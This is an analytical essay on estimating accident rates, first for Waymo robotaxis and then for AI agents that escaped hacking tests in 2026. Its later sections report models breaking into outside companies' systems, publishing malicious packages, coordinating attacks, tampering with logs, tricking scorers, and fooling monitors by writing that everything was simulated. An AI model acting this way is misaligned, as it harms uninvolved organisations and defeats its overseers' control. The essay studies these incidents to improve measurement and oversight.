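A more basic objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues think both comparisons are legitimate. Insurance claims allow a partial test, by comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer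 bodily injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, though the newer-car group presumably still includes some drunk drivers.

Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver to assess single crashes. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. But a careful driver might have been going slower beside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in such places, including their speed.

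### Easier roads and empty cars

Quartz (2026) reports another common objection, that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Both the IIHS study and Waymo leave freeways out of the human figures, but Waymo may still benefit from driving on slower streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody can adjust for this properly, because there are no mileage figures by speed limit. Other conditions may count against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, and driving late at night is usually more dangerous.

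Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. A known or possible injury occurred in 6 of those, and in 15 of the 33 crashes with somebody on board. If the rate for occupied cars had applied to all 64 crashes, about 29 would have involved a known or possible injury, instead of 21. This bias is too small to explain a fivefold difference. Waymo adds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off have fallen by the same 82%.

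### Who counts the miles

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind the company's figures. Waymo responds that journals have peer-reviewed the methods and that anyone can download the data and match each crash to a federal report. The IIHS study is more reassuring because outsiders chose the method and judged the crashes. But they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for crash reports, which can be incomplete. In 2024, NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise, a rival that had failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

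The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold or hidden more than 800 injury crashes, and neither seems likely. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types among all companies' driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If the cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, those should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper's results are consistent with Waymo's, although the mix of crashes can't show how often they happen.

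### New software and new cities

Waymo pools crash data from every version of its software, so the cars that built up the early record differ somewhat from the cars on the road now. Feynman faced the same problem with the Space Shuttle's engines. Splitting Waymo's record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to estimate a reliable crash rate.

The pooled figures have at least been steady. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gave the reduction in injury crashes as 73% at 22 million miles. Waymo put it at 82% after 170 million miles, and it was still 82% after another 100 million. Each total includes the earlier miles, but the overall figure would have changed if the latest 100 million had gone much worse than the rest.

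A short driving record in a new city is weak evidence of how safe the cars are there. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A forecaster predicting Waymo's injury rate in another warm American city would therefore do better to start from its usual rate than from its usual percentage reduction relative to human drivers. None of the five places gets much snow, so the record is little help in predicting the winter injury rate in a city like Minneapolis.

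### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The investigators reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

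Austin's school district documented 19 cases by the end of November, and Atlanta's documented six. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. A car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, none involving a collision. It updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November and issued the recall in December.

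The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, so those citations came from roughly 17 million miles, or one every 1.4 million. A developer with only 1.3 million miles, the 2016 figure, would have had about a 40% chance of receiving no citations. The fault also doesn't appear in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit. It is an accident precursor, like the foam that fell from the Shuttle's tank. Twelve passes without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 22% per pass.

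Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that after the update, the cars did better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). But Austin recorded its 20th case on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January, the city had recorded 23.

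One of the later cases had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Fixing the prediction software could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, so a count that combines both kinds of case can't show whether the software fix worked.

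In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both claims can be true. At the old rate, a fleet driving more than four million miles a week would receive nearly three citations in a typical school week, so several months without any suggest a real improvement, provided that districts kept looking for violations as hard as before. To compare the cars with human drivers, NHTSA would also need to know how many stopped school buses each group encounters. Waymo says its cars encounter thousands a week, but it hasn't published how often they pass them.

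### How far the estimates have narrowed

The published estimates for injuries are now close together. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate by its own method and 19% by the institute's, and its rate of bodily injury claims is 8% of the average driver's. The highest estimate is about 2.4 times the lowest, even though the studies use different human benchmarks. Nobody surveyed the same experts before and after, so it's hard to say how many changed their minds. But anyone who still thinks these cars injure people as often as human drivers do has to explain why hundreds fewer crashes were recorded than would be expected at the human rate.

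The agreement covers Waymo's cars on surface streets in a handful of cities. Freeway safety has to be measured separately, and in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how the cars handle construction zones. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars, which run on different software. Those companies have to report their crashes, but outsiders can't calculate their crash rates as long as the companies keep their mileage private.

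## Incidents with general-purpose AI systems

General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, have no public equivalent of Waymo's mileage. Companies and journalists report what went wrong, but rarely how many times the same thing could have gone wrong and didn't. To get a rate from such reports, an analyst needs a fixed definition of an incident, a count, the exposure, and the share of incidents that anyone detects:

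**incident rate = incidents found ÷ (exposure × share detected)**

Suppose a company finds 12 break-ins by its AI agents in a million runs. If its monitoring catches every break-in, the rate is about 1 in 83,000 runs. If it catches only a quarter of them, there were 48, or about 1 in 21,000 runs. The count will rise if the company improves its monitoring or starts to include failed attempts, even if its agents behave as before.

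### Two collections of news stories

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit reports and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify news articles from around the world.

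The database and the OECD both use broad written definitions. The database accepts events in which somebody alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The OECD separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could have occurred. Both collections include misuse, such as fraud with faked voices, so counting accidents requires sorting the entries first, as CSET did.

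Neither collection records how much people use AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, but people also used AI more. Incidents per use fell by almost half if use tripled over that year, but rose by 30% if use grew by a fifth.

The share of incidents detected is also unknown, and it must vary a lot by type. Journalists will cover a faked video of a president, but they may never hear of a coding agent that deletes a small firm's records. Sometimes even the victim doesn't know. In 2026 Anthropic contacted two organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed. No collection of news stories could have included those cases before Anthropic looked for them.

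### Agents that left their tests

Those two cases are examples of the best-documented kind of accident with AI agents, in which an agent acts on real systems outside a test. Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can hack by having it attack a practice target in an exercise that is supposed to be isolated from anyone else's computers.

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models escaped from such an exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises over six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack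 that agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It reported three cases on 30 July and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target |
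| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost contact with its practice target and broke into an unrelated company's system |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In all four cases the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, hid what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

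Other companies had similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers one that Meta confirmed, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers one involving Google.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic seems to be the only one of these companies to have published how many test runs it conducted. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Three incidents in that many runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% Poisson confidence interval of about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 228,000.

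The fourth case doesn't fit into this calculation, because it came from a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of that set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Software picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These figures allow several different rates:

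| What is counted | Number | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, first search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents, first search | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Incidents, wider search | 4 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Incidents, wider search | 4 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 5,100 times the lowest, although everyone accepts the same events. Two experts' rates could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 only because one divided the number of events by the number of hacking exercise runs and the other divided it by the number of transcripts in the archive.

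The first two rows are more useful for predicting what will happen in hacking exercises, since an agent sorting spreadsheets has little reason to attack anyone. But even 141,006 is probably too large a denominator for the most important question, which is how often a model attacks real systems when it has the chance. Claude could have reached the internet in those 141,006 runs, but Anthropic has not published how many actually had an open connection. The break-in rate would be one in 100 if 600 runs had one, but one in 10,000 if 60,000 did.

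Anthropic ran 150 simulations of an exercise that had no legitimate solution, with an automated system playing the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

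Multiplying these percentages by the number of misconfigured tests would repeat the mistake with the cooking fires, where the two factors referred to different kinds of fire. The automated system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give agents an impossible task. The models that misbehaved also wrote that their surroundings were in some way fake, which was true of the simulation. The percentages do show that the rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the model, so a single rate for "Claude" averages over systems that behave very differently.

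A report of a search that finds no incidents also needs to say how many runs were searched. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had turned up no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but it did not give the number of runs, so readers cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate.

The number of incidents in the OpenAI case depends heavily on what is counted. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst could record the attack as one incident or as 700. Treating it as 700 independent failures would be misleading, because the agents were reading each other's messages. But a single entry would leave out how many agents joined, which an analyst needs to estimate how many will join once an attack starts.

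On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic does not include this case among its four. The case is borderline because whether it belongs depends on whether one counts all unauthorised actions by Claude or only escapes through a misconfiguration.

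### How many cases did the searches miss?

The wider search is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records, because it found all four known cases again. But it relied on Claude to review the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic's experiments with its monitoring tools suggest a weakness in that approach.

Anthropic ran one of its monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written throughout that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. In the case of the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had eventually noticed the harm and written about it.

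A monitor that depends on the model's own account will tend to miss accidents the model has explained away, which are among the most worrying. Anthropic has since built other monitors that can stop a run, and found that they catch these behaviours reliably. The new monitors will probably find more cases per million runs than the old ones did, so later counts won't be directly comparable with the first.

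### The same transcripts, read twice

Anthropic changed its interpretation of these incidents within six weeks. In July it thought the three cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been acting on a false statement in the prompt, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned in explaining away evidence that the systems were real and in pursuing the task recklessly.

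The events were the same, but researchers had run new experiments on them. They took each result from the original run, showed it on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results, whereas during the run itself the model had clearly treated about 1% as signs of the real internet. In another experiment, researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but continued about as often as before. It abandoned its route to publishing the package only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish it.

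The replays also weakened one encouraging finding. In July, Anthropic had cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later if the replays had run longer. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never have stopped.

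Researchers can replay a near miss with an AI agent many times from the same moment and estimate how often it would have been worse. This lets them measure some of the conditional probabilities that the pipe-break panel had to judge. Few other accident investigators can replay events this way, and NASA could not launch Challenger a hundred more times from the same moment to see how often the seal held. The replays are imperfect because another model has to imitate the outside systems and small changes in wording affect the results. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, particularly about whether a model can be said to believe what it writes.

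Outsiders disagree more widely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who disclaim special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence in cases like the Hugging Face attack that agents act of their own volition. The writers worry more about what people will do with powerful tools. Someone who expects AI to resist control could accept every fact in their account and reply that an agent doesn't need a will of its own to do serious damage while pursuing a task. The writers also think software can do terrible harm without being autonomous, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. More break-ins would raise both sides' estimates of ordinary damage from agents, but might not change their estimates of an AI takeover.

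### Agreeing on "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models, and METR reviewed the part about misalignment. They agreed that the risk was low as of July but gave different weight to the reasons, so their agreement may not show experts converging on shared evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop a model from doing something catastrophic in most of the situations considered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the overall rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less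 trust in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

An example with invented numbers shows why this kind of agreement may not last:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The models are capable of causing a catastrophe | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
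| They attempt it, if capable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| The safeguards fail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| **Catastrophe** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 10,000** |
| **Catastrophe, once the models are clearly capable** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 10** |

The two experts start with the same estimate. Then the company trains a stronger model, both accept that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Neither has learned anything new about alignment or safeguards. They already disagreed, but the low capability estimate had hidden it.

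If it instead became certain that the models would attempt a catastrophe whenever they could, the company's original estimate would rise to 1 in 100. The reviewer's would rise only to 1 in 2,000, because the reviewer had already expected misbehaviour and was relying on the models being too weak to succeed.

Real models are becoming more capable, so the first kind of split is more likely. In October 2025 METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited, but disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning. By November 2026 that reason for judging the risk low was weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold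 for automating AI research.

METR's review of Opus 4.6 in March 2026 illustrates another weakness. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because no major incident had come to light in weeks of public use. But in January an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test, and nobody found out until August. METR's statement about the record was still correct because it referred to public use, but METR might have given the record less weight if it had known what Anthropic's monitoring had missed.

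### Who gets to see the evidence

Even two perfectly rational people may still disagree if they see different data, and much of this evidence is private. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have reason to be more reassured than METR was.

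For the November work, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it could have helped competitors. One sceptic of rapid self-improvement replied that too much was missing. He may well have responded the same way to the full version, but there is no way to know.

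*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote this in a personal capacity. She thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their raw evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it without having to trust the investigators' opinions. That would also make it easier to tell whether experts disagree about the facts or about how to interpret them.

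### No forecasts from before and after

Nobody seems to have published forecasts of AI harm that the same people made both before and after these incidents. Comparing such forecasts would be the most direct test of whether the incidents reduced disagreement among experts. The closest baseline is the LEAP panel's ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to the same panel again, it could measure how far the answers moved and whether their spread shrank.

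It would be hard to attribute any change in opinion to the break-ins, however. Mother Jones describes a sharp rise in alarm among people who already feared an AI takeover, and some shift among former sceptics, but names METR's report on the speed of research as the most influential new evidence. The people quoted were also already among the most worried. If they become more worried while most sceptics keep their views, disagreement grows.

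Forecasters could learn more from future incidents by predicting how many will occur. If one expects two more break-ins from tests in the coming year and another expects 50, they will know within a year who was closer. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as one incident, including whether a break-in by 700 cooperating agents does.

### What the new laws will count

Three sets of rules will require companies to report some incidents to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed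 to provoke it.

Anthropic's four cases probably fall outside this definition, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's case is less clear. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to trick the software that scored them and to tamper with logs, but it is debatable whether that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. A state register that leaves out most of the year's best-known agent accidents would provide few precursors to count.

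New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, so it comes closest to covering break-ins like those of 2026. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption excludes incidents during testing.

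These duties should raise the share of serious incidents that someone outside the company hears about, and legal definitions are at least more stable than editors' judgements. However, none of the three requires a company to report exposure. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The state will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, but without exposure figures nobody will be able to convert the counts into rates. Waymo voluntarily published exposure figures for its cars. An AI company that can search 481 million transcripts could also state in each report how many runs had the same kind of access and how it searched them.

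## Risk models: how much one documented step narrows the total

If AI companies published exposure figures with their incident reports, analysts could calculate how often agents take a dangerous step such as breaking out of a test. A catastrophe would require several more steps, so knowing the rate of one step would resolve only part of the disagreement about the total risk. The size of that part depends on how much people disagree about the other steps and whether those disagreements are related. Analysts can calculate it with quantitative risk models, which include an estimate for every step.

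### From a scenario to a distribution

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted methods from nuclear safety and finance to AI. They begin with a scenario, such as criminals using AI to hold a company's data to ransom, and multiply three terms:

**risk = how often the sequence starts × probability that it runs to the end × harm if it does**

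This is the precursor identity with harm added. Modellers then split the probability into steps, each conditional on the ones before it. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model's abilities. But a detailed chain can leave out routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for when estimating the total probability directly. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same step.

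For each step, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The modellers fit a curve to these answers. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the curve has a minimum a, a peak m and a maximum b, and its mean is:

**mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6**

If the curve runs from 10 to 100 attacks and peaks at 20, the mean is about 32. An analyst who multiplied best guesses would use 20 and underestimate the average harm.

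A computer then draws a value for every step, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution for the total. Each round takes all its values from one expert, which preserves any general outlook behind that person's answers. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each 50%. Their totals are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. If the computer mixed their answers freely, the average would be 9%, and half the results would be 5%, which matches neither expert's total.

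### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application of the method. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack, all of them misuse, so its figures are not estimates of the probability of AI accidents. But it shows where experts disagree when they have to put a number on each step.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, at five levels of AI ability. They did this first alone and then after an online discussion led by superforecasters. Each level was defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. For example, an expert might be asked how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if the hardest task its AI can solve is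 a particular hacking puzzle.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step succeeds. For quantities, they also differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers caution that this could simply be because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If attackers already succeed at a step 60% of the time, AI can raise that by at most a factor of 1.67, whereas the number of attackers could grow a hundredfold.

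The ceiling matters much less for rare accidents. If one expert gives a step a 1 in 10 chance and another gives it 1 in 10,000, their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 and neither is close to 1. The pipe-break panel seems to have disagreed most about a probability of this kind, the chance that a crack grows into a large break. So the ransomware result is a poor reason to expect agreement about the probabilities in a model of AI catastrophe.

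Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the rest of the group's, but for others the two were almost unrelated (the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI system to play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare it with human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the AI system's in some cases. The researchers advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

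### When there is no attacker

Murray and colleagues expect their general method to work for loss of control too, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Accidents have no attackers to count, and there is no pre-AI rate of loss of control to use as a baseline.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) models accidents more directly. In its model, an agent makes repeated attempts at a task. After each attempt, the agent has completed the task as approved, stopped safely, exceeded its permitted limits, or decided to try again. Exposure is the number of attempts the operator allows.

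Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 10% chance of completing the task, a 5% chance of stopping and a 0.1% chance of exceeding its limits. If it can keep trying indefinitely, the chance that it eventually exceeds them is 0.1 ÷ 15.1, or about 0.7%. If the task is impossible, the agent has no chance of completing it, and the figure rises to 0.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 2%. An evaluation that allowed only one attempt would report 0.1%. In this invented example, the same agent's failure rate varies twentyfold depending on how many attempts it gets and whether the task is possible. Benchmarks typically report a rate at one fixed limit on attempts, and incident reports describe a single run, so a modeller can't easily combine them.

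### Settling one step of six

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and experts' estimates of each have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If the estimates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of experts are then within a factor of three of the middle answer. If an expert's answer at one step is unrelated to their answers at the others, high and low answers partly cancel, and the spread of the total is:

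**total spread = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆²)**

If six steps each have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the total spread is √(6 × 0.5²), or 1.22 orders of magnitude. If a good record settles one step completely, the total falls to √(5 × 0.5²), or 1.12. Two-thirds of experts would then be within a factor of 13 of the middle estimate, instead of a factor of 17. To halve the total spread, researchers would have to settle five of the six steps.

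The result is very different if most of the disagreement is about one step:

| Experts' disagreement | Total spread | Step settled | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at all six steps, unrelated | 1.22 | Any | 1.12 |
| 2 at one step and 0.5 at five, unrelated | 2.29 | The large one | 1.12 |
| 2 at one step and 0.5 at five, unrelated | 2.29 | A small one | 2.24 |
| 0.5 at all six steps, partly related (correlation 0.5) | 2.29 | Any | 1.94 |
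| 0.5 at all six steps, always in the same direction | 3.0 | Any | 2.5 |

The middle three rows all start with a spread of 2.29, so a survey that asked only for the total could not distinguish between them. But one good record could cut that spread by half or barely change it, depending on the row. Murray and colleagues point out that asking about each step lets researchers find the most influential disagreement and study it first.

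In the last row the spreads add up, as they did for the two experts who were a factor of 729 apart. Settling one step removes half an order of magnitude from the total spread, compared with a tenth of an order of magnitude in the first row. It could remove more, because an expert who turns out to be wrong about one step may reconsider the others.

A rough record narrows the total almost as much as an exact one. A count of eight events leaves an uncertainty of about 0.15 orders of magnitude in the rate. In the first row, that would reduce the total spread to 1.13, compared with 1.12 for an exact rate. Once analysts have a rough count for one step, they would do better to work on another step than to refine that count.

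Unfortunately, the easiest steps to count are often ones people already roughly agree on. For instance, twenty years of nuclear records improved the count of cracks and leaks but not the estimates of how often a crack or leak leads to a large break.

Real risk models may not have one dominant step either. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues checked how much each of four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contributed to the uncertainty in the total, and no single factor was enough to explain it in any of the nine scenarios. If the four contributed equally and independently, knowing one of them exactly would reduce the spread in the total by only 13%. But most of the underlying estimates came from the simulated experts, so this is weak evidence about how people disagree.

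Settling whether tests underestimate an AI model's abilities may be more valuable than settling any single step. Tests can underestimate them because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately did badly. Either would make the estimates too low at every step that relies on those tests. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an underestimate would outweigh any other number in their models if they included it. Two experts who disagree about whether to trust the tests will disagree in the same direction at every step.

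### Old models, old records

The arithmetic so far is correct only if a settled step stays settled. That is roughly true of a pipe that stays in place for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that retraining, new tools and new data can each invalidate earlier evidence of safety. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks instead of incident reports partly because they considered the reports too scarce and thought they might not be informative about newer models.

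Suppose each model completes the same number of runs, and an analyst gives each model's record half the weight of the next model's. The weights add up to at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the company's record never counts for more than two models' worth of runs, however long the company operates. If the analyst gave every model's record full weight, the total would grow without limit as the company added models.

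The main reply is that AI systems build up new records very quickly. If each model completes three times as many runs as the one before, then by the time its successor arrives, an analyst could discard the records of all older models and lose only a third of the data. At a million runs a day, an analyst can use a new model's failure-free record to rule out all but very low failure rates within weeks, though only for failures that could have happened in those runs.

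Some failures also persist from one model to the next. Several Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so the earliest case would have been a useful warning about the later ones. But the share of simulated runs with severely harmful actions ranged from 12% to 82% across models. Records from older models may therefore be more useful for predicting what can go wrong with a newer model than how often it will.

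*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), which deals with self-driving cars, observes that developers tend either to reuse all of their old evidence after a change or to discard it. It proposes a cautious method in between. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why caution matters. Suppose an old record supports a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, and an analyst is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. If it is worse, the analyst assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is:

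**0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000**

Nearly all of the overall probability comes from the analyst's 10% doubt, so a longer record of the old version would hardly lower it, but running both versions on the same tasks might. If that comparison raised the analyst's confidence to 99%, the overall probability would fall to about 1 in 900,000.

### A fix after every incident

Companies usually change their safeguards after an incident, which makes it harder to estimate incident rates from the record. If a company did this every time, each set of safeguards would have at most one incident on record. When a rate is estimated from the time until a single incident, its 95% confidence interval spans a factor of almost 150. Pooling incidents across sets of safeguards gives a more precise rate, but that rate describes a mix of safeguards the company no longer uses.

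People can also disagree about how far to discount an old failure after a fix, as with the Shuttle's engines. Some caution is reasonable, because NASA's redesign after Challenger reduced the Shuttle's risk by only about 40%, and Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

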